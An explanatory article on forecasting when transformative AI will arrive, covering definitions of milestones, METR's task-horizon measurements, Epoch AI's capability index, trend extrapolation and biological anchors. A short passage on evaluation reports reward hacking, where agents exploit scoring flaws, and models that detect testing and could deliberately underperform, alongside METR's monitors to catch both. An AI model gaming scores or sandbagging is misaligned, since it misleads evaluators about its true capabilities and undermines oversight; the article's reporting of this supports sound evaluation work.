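# Estimating how soon transformative AI will arrive, and deciding how much attention distant prospects deserve

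## What is being forecast, and what the terms mean

Transformative AI is AI that would change society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. AI companies, academics, professional forecasters and small research groups all publish estimates of when it will arrive. Many of these estimates start from how fast AI is improving.

People who set research agendas, write laws or give money away can use these estimates to decide whether a development that may be decades off, and may never happen, should change what they do this year. They face an empirical question (when will transformative AI arrive?) and a question about priorities (how much should a possibly distant prospect count now?), and the answer to one bears on the other. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, put the chance of transformative AI within twenty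 years at 10% or more. He was then helping to set priorities at the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving. He wrote that the funder would probably still have focused on the risks of AI without that estimate, but that the estimate was important to ranking them as high as he planned to.

Published dates range from 2027 into the next century. This is partly because forecasters disagree about AI, and partly because they use similar names for different events and different methods to reduce their uncertainty to a single year.

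### Transformative AI

Karnofsky gave a rough definition, which is the comparison with the agricultural and industrial revolutions, and a more detailed one. Under the detailed definition any of the following would count:

- AI able to do everything that human scientists do, without their help, in developing a technology that then drives a transition of that size;
- AI able to do the work that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or earned more than half of its wages, at roughly what people cost;
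- technology with AI at its centre, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that becomes the main driver of such a transition.

Transformative AI need not resemble a human mind. Karnofsky wanted a loose term because AI might remake society through only a few abilities. A system that read the scientific literature, proposed hypotheses and designed experiments to test them could speed up science enormously while failing at many tasks people find easy. Transformative AI could therefore arrive before AI that matches people in every ability.

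Readers have tended to underestimate how large a change "transformative" refers to. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* (2019), Muehlhauser reported that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it, perhaps because they had heard so much about a "4th industrial revolution". He charted six measures of human well-being and power across recorded history, and the change that followed the original industrial revolution was much larger than any other, including those around the Black Death and the two world wars. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) applies the same standard to the effects on business and surveillance that commentators were then calling transformative, and finds that they fall far short.

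Even so, the forecast date could refer to the arrival of the AI or of the changed society. Muehlhauser's note doesn't require the impact to have happened by the forecast year, as long as AI has more or less locked it in. The philosopher Toby Ord, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), sets a threshold that combines capability with effect. Transformative AI must be capable of taking over the world if its goals conflict with human ones, and it must be doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress.

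### Milestones of ability

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that matches skilled people at nearly all non-physical work, but definitions vary. OpenAI's definition is "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI forecasting in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, disputed a claim that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 already met it.

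*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of AI experts, forecasters with strong records ("superforecasters") and the public, defines AGI much more strictly. The system must be commercially available and, in every mainly non-physical occupation, must outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks. It must do so for no more than five times the cost of human labour.

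Another group has largely abandoned the term. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a mathematical model of AI progress, has a ladder of narrower milestones in its place:

- An automated coder is AI for which the leading AI company would sooner dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- A superhuman AI researcher, in the wording of Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, is AI that a company would prefer to a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Such a system needs what the modellers call research taste, meaning skill in choosing research directions, picking experiments and learning from the results.
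- Top-expert-dominating AI, or TED-AI, equals or beats the best human experts in almost every kind of mental work.

The modellers also give each milestone a budget, since a machine that needed a whole data centre to replace one engineer would change little.

| Milestone | What the AI has to match | Range of work | Limit on cost or resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI (Karnofsky) | No human standard in the rough definition; a transition on the scale of the industrial revolution | Any | None in the rough definition |
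| AGI (Forecasting Research Institute) | The 90th-percentile professional of 2025 | Every mainly non-physical occupation | Five times the cost of human labour |
| Automated coder (AI Futures Project) | A company's human coders, working without AI | Coding at an AI company | 5% of the company's computing power |
| Superhuman AI researcher (AI Futures Project) | The best human AI researchers, working without AI | All AI research, coding included | 1% of computing power for research taste, 5% for coding |
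| TED-AI (AI Futures Project) | Top human experts | Virtually all cognitive tasks; in the model, 95% of US remote jobs | The resources of a large technology company, with three months to prepare |

TED-AI and the institute's AGI are similar, and the AI Futures Project labels TED-AI "AGI" in its charts, but a system could meet either definition without meeting the other. TED-AI has to equal top experts, while the institute requires only a system better than nine in ten professionals. The institute is stricter about price and coverage, so a system that could do every job but cost twenty times a professional's wage would not qualify as its AGI. The automated coder is far less capable than either, and a company that had one could still rely on people to decide which experiments are worth running.

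The same group has also changed its milestones. In April 2025 its headline milestone was the "superhuman coder", roughly an AI as productive as a company would be if all its coders matched its best one, worked thirty times faster and each existed in thirty copies. The automated coder has a weaker efficiency requirement, so a date forecast for one doesn't apply to the other.

Someone must also decide that the event has happened. The Forecasting Research Institute's panelists forecast the year in which more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists. This is partly a forecast of the panel's opinion, which may lag behind the technology.

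### How far a definition can move a date

Cotra (2026) warns in *Six milestones for AI automation* that, for people who expect powerful AI within a few years, a change of definition can easily double or triple the median forecast. Her example is her own earlier definition, which counted AI research as fully automated if dismissing the leading company's whole technical staff would slow its technical progress by less than 25%. She calls the 25% figure arbitrary and asks what other figures would mean.

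In every major industry so far, removing the people would cut output by 100%, because machines such as tractors can't do the work alone. Cotra's "adequacy" is the point when that loss first drops below 100%, so that machines alone can just about keep the work going, however badly. Parity comes when removing the AI would slow the work more than removing all the humans would. People may still be better at many parts of the job at that point, so losing them would still slow the work. Supremacy comes when removing the humans would raise output, as it already does in chess if the goal is the most wins per dollar. Her 25% threshold lies somewhat beyond parity. The automated coder is, in effect, parity for coding alone.

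Cotra applies the three thresholds to AI research and AI production, the two fields she expects to set the pace for the rest, which gives the six milestones of her title. AI production covers chips, the factories that make them, power plants and everything else needed to build and run AI. In April 2026, she expected AI research to reach adequacy within a couple of years and thought parity could follow a couple of years later. She argues in the full text on Planned Obsolescence that at parity, AI research would have the equivalent of millions of researchers, up from thousands now, and that supremacy would follow within another year. The production milestones would take longer, because AI would first have to master mining, electrical engineering and semiconductor manufacturing, and people or machines would have to build enough robots.

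If "a couple" means two, she describes waits of about two, four and five years for milestones that a newspaper might all call "AI that automates AI research". The longest wait is two and a half times the shortest. If she had expected adequacy in thirty years, the same three-year spread would have lengthened the wait by only a tenth, and few readers would have cared which milestone she meant.

Precise definitions have limits too. Cotra points out that nobody will notice when AI reaches adequacy in AI research, because no company would hand its research over to machines that could barely do it. Ord, writing for Forethought, compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers in the valley can sensibly talk about being inside the cloud or above it, and can pack for each. Once the first haze surrounds them, they may argue about whether they are in it yet. He concludes that the vague terms are still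 useful, but become less so as AGI gets closer.

The wording of a question can also change the forecast date, even when the events described don't really differ. A 2023 survey of AI academics, which the AI Futures Project cites, produced a median of 2047 for unaided machines outperforming humans at every possible task, and 2116 for full automation of all occupations. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task better than people could presumably do every occupation. The 69-year gap between the medians therefore reflects how people answer such questions more than it reflects anything about AI.

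### Dates as probabilities

A careful forecaster gives a probability distribution rather than a single year. The distribution divides 100% of the forecaster's belief among the years in which the event might happen and the possibility that it never will. The median is the date by which the event is as likely as not to have happened. The mode is the most likely year.

In AI forecasts, the median and the mode usually differ because the distribution is lopsided. An event that has not happened yet cannot arrive before today, but progress might stall for a decade or much longer. The distribution therefore peaks in the near future and has a long tail of later dates, which makes the median later than the mode.

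Ord works through a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, as it stood in early 2026, for when AI will reach the level of top experts. The most likely year is 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance that it would happen by then. The cumulative probability passes 50% in 2030. The middle 80% of the distribution runs from 2027 to some time after 2050, which leaves a one-in-five chance that the true date lies outside that range. Ord thinks a policymaker who heard all this would reasonably conclude that Kokotajlo has "no idea when it will happen". He considers this a better summary than "four years", though it undersells the information in the forecast.

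Many readers missed this distinction in *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed scenario in which superhuman AI arrives in 2027, and took the title for a firm prediction. In November 2025 the writers added a note explaining that 2027 had been their modal year at publication and that their medians were somewhat later. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had been 2028, and that of his co-author Eli Lifland 2031, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. When the group published new estimates that winter, the *Guardian*, the *Independent* and other papers compared the old mode with new medians or new model outputs and reported a delay. That comparison exaggerated the actual delay, since Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030. By November 2026 the group had moved its dates earlier again.

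Modellers often run a forecasting simulation thousands of times, drawing each uncertain quantity at random, and report the median of the resulting dates. They can also set every quantity to its own median and run the model once. The two methods sometimes give clearly different years, and it is rarely clear from a headline which one was used.

Many forecasts are also conditional. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts when AGI would arrive if it came before 2100. Their median answer was 2050, and their median probability that it would come before 2100 was 80%. Together, these figures imply that the chance of AGI by 2050 is closer to 40% than 50%, though this estimate is rough because the two medians may come from different experts. Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project has assumed in its forecasts that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. If governments enforced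 a pause, AGI would arrive later than forecast, but that wouldn't make the forecast wrong.

### Two meanings of "horizon"

In ordinary planning, a time horizon is a period of future calendar time. Ord uses the phrase this way when he gives a book a time horizon of about five years to have real impact. In AI forecasting, the phrase more often refers to a measurement by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, that does not indicate how far off an event is.

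METR's measure, here called the task horizon, is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes with a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and finds the task length at which the AI succeeds half the time. In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The estimate refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model worked. An AI usually finishes the tasks it can do much faster than a person. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the human times are probably longer than those in ordinary work, because the people timed knew less about each task than a professional doing it as part of a regular job.

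A longer task horizon generally goes with a shorter wait, which makes the two easy to confuse. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the task horizon an automated coder would need, at 80% success, from three years to one. Those figures measure a job by how long it would take a human programmer. His median estimate of the wait for an automated coder was a little over two years at the time.

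## Measuring the pace of AI progress

A task horizon describes one model, but measuring the pace of progress requires comparable scores for many models released over several years. Few tests stay useful that long. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) note in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that most benchmarks (fixed sets of problems with a scoring rule) saturate within years or even months. The best models then get nearly everything right, so their scores no longer show which is better. METR addresses this by using tasks that take people from seconds to more than a day. The research institute Epoch AI puts many benchmarks on a common scale.

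### How METR measures a task horizon

METR set out its method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) and has kept the main steps since. It starts with self-contained tasks that a program can score automatically, such as writing a function or training a classifier. Most of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

METR then pays professionals, with about five years' relevant experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. A typical task gets about four human attempts, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a statistical re-analysis of the public data. METR combines the successful times with a geometric mean, which is less distorted by one very slow attempt than an ordinary average is. For the 29% of tasks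 without a valid timing, for instance because too few people succeeded, METR used an expert's estimate.

METR then connects each AI model to a scaffold, software that lets the model use tools and work through many steps. Staff adjust this set-up on a small set of practice tasks, then run the agent six times on every task in a separate test set. Reviewers look for runs in which the agent got credit without doing the task, and rescore them.

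This produces a list of successes and failures, each paired with a human time. For each model, METR fits a logistic curve to the list:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

Here p is the probability of success, and t is the time the task takes a human. A more capable model has a higher α, and β sets how steeply p falls as tasks get longer. The formula uses the logarithm of t, so an increase from one hour to two counts the same as an increase from ten hours to twenty. The 50% horizon is the value of t at which p is 0.5, and the 80% horizon is the value at which p is 0.8.

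For example, the first published horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5, which tdo (2025) relayed in *tdko's Shortform*, were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. The longer horizon is about 5.5 times the shorter one, or roughly two and a half doublings, and the odds of success fall from 4:1 to 1:1 between them. This makes β about 0.56, so each doubling of task length cuts the odds by about 43%. On the same curve, GPT-5 has a 66% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 26% chance of completing an eight-hour task. Its 99% horizon would be about half a minute. METR doesn't report 99% horizons, partly because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could change the result.

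A 50% horizon reflects which tasks of a given length a model can do more than it reflects luck, so a model that fails a task will often fail it again. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across models. In 83% of the sets of repeated runs, every run had the same outcome, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent.

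To measure the pace of progress, METR plots the logarithm of the horizon against release date for models that set a new record when they came out, and fits a straight line. A straight line on this scale means exponential growth, and its slope gives the doubling time. METR's first paper on horizons, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), reports that the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. It also reports that the best models of early 2025 almost always succeeded on tasks that take people less than four minutes, but less than 10% of the time on tasks that take more than about four hours.

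Using a 50% reliability threshold rather than 80% makes little difference to the measured growth rate. Ord notes in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that the task length models can complete doubled every 212 days at 50% and every 213 days at 80%. Task lengths are much shorter at 80%, however, and on that trend models reach a given length at 80% reliability about 14 months after they reach it at 50%.

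### How firm the growth rate is

In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* expanded the original set of 170 tasks to 228. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 that were confusing, badly scored or easy to cheat on, and revised 53 others. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or longer rose from 14 to 31. The recent doubling times shortened, as the table shows. It includes 95% confidence intervals where METR gave them.

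| Models released | Doubling time, 170 tasks | Doubling time, 228 tasks | Growth per year at the newer rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| From 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) | 7-fold |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

Anyone who extrapolates the trend has to choose one of these rates. After two years, the fastest gives a horizon more than twenty times as long as the slowest.

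The two task sets give the same overall doubling time, 196 days, partly because METR carried over the oldest models' earlier scores instead of rerunning them. Among the models it did rerun, estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which steepened the trend line. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty. Changing the tasks, but not the models, therefore shortened the doubling time since 2023 by a fifth. The choice of tasks could matter even more than this comparison suggests, because the two sets share 155 tasks and, as *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) points out, are not independent replications.

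The human times are another weak point, because METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with the uncertainty in human times included. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were much less stable. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would multiply or divide them by 2.3, and counting failed human attempts raised them by 28–47%. The doubling time could also change if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested.

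METR assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. Nguyen and Fithian question this assumption and instead use the data to estimate how hard tasks of each length are. They find that difficulty rises steadily over most of the range but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. Improving from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than improving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. When they plot the models' estimated abilities directly, without converting them to minutes, the points almost match METR's published trend. The trend therefore seems to track growing ability on these tasks well, even where the number of minutes describes that ability poorly.

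### Models that outgrow the tasks

By early 2026 the best models could complete most tasks in even the enlarged set, which METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes as nearly saturated. This makes the horizon hard to estimate, because the 50% point depends on a model's failures, and a strong model fails on few tasks. Those few are also the long tasks that METR is least likely to have timed.

The confidence intervals widened accordingly. In the January update, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes, with an upper bound 2.3 times that estimate. Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had a horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In January, Cotra had predicted that the record would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March she thought that prediction much too low, though she did not take the 12-hour estimate literally (Cotra 2026,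 *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with an estimate of at least 16 hours and an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. That interval lies entirely within the one for Opus 4.6, so the measurements can't establish that the newer model was better, let alone by how much. METR noted on its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

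Longer tasks would help, but calibrating them takes a lot of human work. A one-month task is 167 working hours, so four timed attempts would take four months of professional work before any AI was tested. Cotra, who now works at METR, doubted that her colleagues could build tasks of the same kind that were hard enough to challenge agents through 2026. She noted that agents had already written a web browser and a C compiler, which would take one person weeks or months. The results were imperfect, but better than the agents' measured horizons suggested.

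On 20 November 2026, METR published new measurements in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). It adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, whose answers no program can check. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in *MIT Technology Review*. Models did worse on work that called for judgment. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

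AI progress has become harder to measure because models can do most of the tasks that are quick to score, and the tasks they still fail at often have no agreed score. Tasks such as choosing a good research question are slow to score because someone has to read each answer, and people may disagree about it. These tasks are relevant to whether AI can take over AI research, where the choice of question matters as much as writing the code.

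### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's approach doesn't need human times. It estimates a capability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark from published scores, using a formula that Ho and colleagues describe:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is a slope that depends on how widely the benchmark's questions vary in difficulty. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. If C equals D, the model scores 50%.

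Models can be compared without all taking the same tests. If one model has scores on an easy and a medium benchmark, and another has scores on the medium benchmark and a hard one, the shared benchmark is enough to place both models and all three benchmarks on a single scale. Ho and colleagues fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They set the zero point at WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, and gave it a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65, so the formula predicts WinoGrande scores of about 83% and 93%. A further gain of 0.55, the average yearly gain among the best models, would add only three more points. On a harder benchmark, the same gain could take a model from failing most questions to passing most. The public index uses the same method with larger numbers, placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

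The index agrees fairly well with METR's results. Capability scores account for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the task horizon, and the yearly gain of 0.55 corresponds to a horizon that doubles every four to five months. This agreement is useful support, though both measures draw on similar kinds of work.

A single number also hides specialisation. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the opposite. The index also shares any flaws in the benchmarks it is built from. These lean towards mathematics and reasoning, and Ho and colleagues say they fall far short of covering all economically useful tasks.

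### Whether progress has sped up

Ho and colleagues found a break in the trend in April 2024. The best capability score rose by 0.35 units a year before then and 0.69 afterwards, almost twice as fast. This alone is weak evidence of an acceleration, because their method also found one in 38% of simulated histories that had none. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports a similar acceleration, of 40%, in METR's data in October 2024.

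Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested the question more strictly, using four measures: the capabilities index, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, an index built from mathematics benchmarks and another built from WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. The researchers tried eight kinds of curve on each measure, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date. They fitted each curve to the early data only, scored its predictions for the next six months, then added another data point and repeated the process, so that a curve that merely bent to fit past results would score badly.

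Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Two straight lines fit the data best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves fit nearly as well, so the test supports a speed-up but does not establish how large it is or whether it will continue.

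WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, and Epoch suggests that companies haven't trained for such conditions. The benchmark also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, perhaps too little to reveal a change. The three measures that did show acceleration mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a program can check answers. Companies can use such checks for reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for correct results. Progress may have been slower on work that is hard to check, and METR's November results are consistent with that.

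Lewis (2026) raises a more basic objection to any claim of acceleration in *General capability*, arguing that no measure of AI capability has equal units, in the way that each degree Celsius is the same amount of warming. Without equal units, "twice as fast" depends on the scale. For much the same models, the capabilities index climbs steadily while the task horizon grows exponentially, so progress looks constant on one scale and explosive on the other. Lewis's point doesn't remove the break in 2024, which appears on several scales, but it is a good reason not to treat a factor of two as a physical quantity. The same caution applies to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, puts the pace at Anthropic since October 2025 at roughly twice the earlier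 rate.

### Compute and algorithms

AI improves partly because companies train models with more computation, or compute, and partly because better algorithms get more from the same compute. Forecasters often multiply the amount of compute by the efficiency of the algorithms to get a single quantity, effective compute. If algorithms become six times as efficient in a year, a model trained with the same compute as last year's has six times the effective compute. The distinction between the two inputs still matters because adding compute requires chips, power and money, while improving algorithms requires research.

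The two have grown together, which makes their effects hard to separate. Ho and colleagues used families of models that Meta had trained at several sizes with the same methods. Within a family, differences in capability should come from compute alone:

C = k ln(F) + b

F is the number of operations used in training, k is the return on extra compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms. k averaged 0.168 across three model families, so using ten times the compute adds about 0.39 to capability, or about eight months of progress at the usual rate. Among the best models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing 0.297 by k and taking the exponential gives about 6, so the compute needed for a given capability fell about sixfold each year.

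On these figures, better algorithms supplied 0.3 of the yearly gain of 0.55, or a little over half. This estimate is very uncertain. Two of the families imply yearly efficiency gains of fourfold and fivefold, and the third implies twentyfold. The full range runs from no gain to fiftyfold. The formula also assumes that better algorithms help small and large models equally, which may be false. *My picture of the present in AI* informally estimates the algorithmic share of progress at perhaps 60% or 80%.

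In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that algorithms have dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. He reports that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and that public estimates of training compute have typically been too high. An outsider who overestimates the compute behind a new model will credit too little of its improvement to algorithms. Kaplan still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since researchers need it to test their ideas.

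Kaplan was replying to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had proposed that companies pace their work partly by pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Loss is precise, but it doesn't capture gains from reinforcement learning, which comes afterwards. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7) had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the post. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its reasoning model o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149. Ho and colleagues' separate estimates also show the Sonnet models improving, from 1.81 to 2.22, which is about nine months of average progress.

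### Passing tests and doing the work

A model can pass a test without having the ability the test is meant to measure. In reward hacking, an agent exploits a flaw in the scoring, for example by producing the output the scoring program checks for without solving the problem. METR searches for reward hacking with keyword filters, AI reviewers and people, and any case they miss inflates the measured time horizon. The measured horizon could also be too short, because models can often detect that they are being tested and could deliberately underperform. METR has improved its monitors to catch this as well as cheating.

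Legitimate successes can also overstate how useful a model is. METR's tasks have complete instructions, involve nobody else and are scored automatically. Agents did worse on the messier tasks in the original study. In later work, their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the whole result instead of relying on an automatic score. METR reported in a March 2026 note that many code changes that pass SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems scored by automatic tests, would not be merged into the projects they were written for.

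METR found similar exponential trends in time horizons in several other domains, but at very different levels, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. The measure hardly works in some areas. Nguyen and Fithian cite two studies, one of video tasks and one of a broad range of economically relevant tasks, in which the time a task takes humans poorly predicted whether an AI would succeed.

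In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) compares the benchmarks with data that OpenAI and Google released on AI use in their own research. He converts models' capability scores into METR-style horizons at 80% success and finds them 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The converted horizons are extrapolations, so part of the gap may come from the conversion. A constant 33-fold gap would also amount to only five doublings, or about 22 months at the 131-day rate. Naam's more serious finding is that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trend implies. Four months is a short period, but if the difference lasts, the doubling times in METR's data are too short to describe real research work.

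## Turning a pace into a date

A forecaster who knows the current task horizon and its doubling time needs only a target to calculate a date. The wait is the number of doublings still needed, multiplied by the time each one takes:

wait = doubling time × log₂(target horizon ÷ current horizon)

Suppose the best AI had a 50% horizon of 16 hours in March 2026, close to METR's figure for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and the target is 2,000 hours, or a year of full-time work. The target is 125 times the starting horizon, or about seven doublings. At METR's original rate of seven months per doubling, this takes 49 months, until April 2030. At 4.3 months, METR's rate for models released since 2023, it takes 30 months, until September 2028. At 2.9 months, the rate since 2024, it takes 20 months, until November 2027.

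The starting point is uncertain too. At 4.3 months per doubling, reaching 2,000 hours would take 34 months from the bottom of METR's interval for that model (8.5 hours) and 22 months from the top (55 hours).

The formula also assumes that the trend will hold. The AI Futures Project uses the rule of thumb that a trend will continue for about as long as it has already lasted. METR's data begin in 2019, so the rule would support extrapolating to the early 2030s but not to 2050.

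### Which horizon would be enough

In December 2025 Kokotajlo wondered whether an 80% horizon of one month would be enough for an automated coder, or whether the horizon would have to be 100 years. The table applies the formula to targets across that range, starting from 16 hours and using 50% horizons throughout.

| Target, in human working time | Doublings needed | Wait at 7 months each | Wait at 4.3 months | Wait at 2.9 months |
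|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month (167 hours) | 3.4 | 24 months | 15 months | 10 months |
| One year (2,000 hours) | 7.0 | 49 months | 30 months | 20 months |
| Three years (6,000 hours) | 8.6 | 60 months | 37 months | 25 months |
| 100 years (200,000 hours) | 13.6 | 95 months | 59 months | 39 months |

At the middle rate, the wait ranges from 15 to 59 months depending on the target. For a one-year target, it ranges from 20 to 49 months depending on the rate. The target therefore matters at least as much as the rate, and forecasters have much less evidence about it. Requiring 80% reliability would lengthen every wait. At the middle rate, it would add about 11 months if the gap between the two horizons is as wide as it was for GPT-5.

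Nobody knows which task horizon amounts to full automation, or whether any finite one does. Cotra gives a reason to think that a fairly short one might be enough. People can often finish a month-long project sooner by writing a design document and working on separate pieces, but they can't usefully divide a one-hour job such as debugging a failing test, because each step depends on the one before. Cotra suspects that most software projects lasting many months are bundles of tasks that take a few weeks each. If so, AI agents that could consistently do 80-hour tasks might keep a project of any size going, with some acting as managers. An 80-hour horizon is only 2.3 doublings from 16 hours, although doing such tasks consistently means succeeding well over 50% of the time.

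She doubts that this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody working on it needs to understand the whole might itself be a two-month task. The target may also need to be higher, because METR times people who are new to each task. An AI with a one-year horizon might still be a poor replacement for someone who has worked on the same system for five years.

### Biological anchors

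Before anyone measured task horizons, several forecasters estimated how much computation the human brain does and when computers would match it. The AI Futures Project's history of the method begins with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 predicted human-level AI by 2010 and in 1999 moved the date to 2040. Around 2000, the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted it for 2029, and Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, gave it a 50% chance of arriving by 2028.

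Cotra's *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), usually known as the biological anchors report, developed this idea into a full model. It estimates when a developer could afford enough computation to train a transformative model. This requires estimating how much computation the training would take with 2020 algorithms and how fast the affordable amount would grow.

Cotra treated the brain as proof that some amount of computation can produce general intelligence. She didn't know which amount was the right comparison, so she used six and gave each a weight. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* sets them out:

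| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Median operations | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | All the computation one brain does from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A network as powerful as the brain, with feedback within about 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | The same power, with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
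| Neural network, long horizon | Feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | All the computation in nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that every anchor is much too low. "Horizon" has a third meaning here, which is roughly how much experience the model needs before anyone can tell whether a change has made it better or worse. A model learning to predict the next word gets feedback at once, while one learning to run a company might wait years. Cotra considered the horizon the largest source of uncertainty in the report.

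She also assumed that algorithms would double in efficiency every two to three years and that the price of computation would halve every two and a half. Spending on the largest training run would double every two years from 2025, up to 1% of the largest economy's GDP. The result was an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050. She described the draft's numbers as "very much in flux", and by 2022 she had moved her own median to 2040.

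Progress then ran well ahead of these assumptions. Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, compares them with Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025. Cotra had expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. She was close on spending and chip prices. Most of the error came from algorithmic efficiency, which she expected to grow about 30% a year but which tripled each year. (Ho and colleagues' later estimate is sixfold.) Cotra had relied mainly on one paper about image recognition, where the computation needed for a fixed result fell 44-fold in seven years, and had then assumed slower progress for transformative AI. She wrote at the time that she had researched this input least.

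A rough calculation shows how much the error mattered. GPT-3, the most advanced model of 2020, took about 10²³ operations to train, and the medium-horizon anchor is about 11.5 factors of ten higher. Effective compute would reach the anchor in 2041 if it grew 3.6-fold a year, and in 2031 if it grew 10.7-fold. Cotra's median was later than 2041 partly because she expected growth to level off. In 2023, the researcher Tom Davidson extended her model to include AI that speeds up its own development, which gave a median of 2043. When John Crox reran that version with Epoch's data, the median was 2030.

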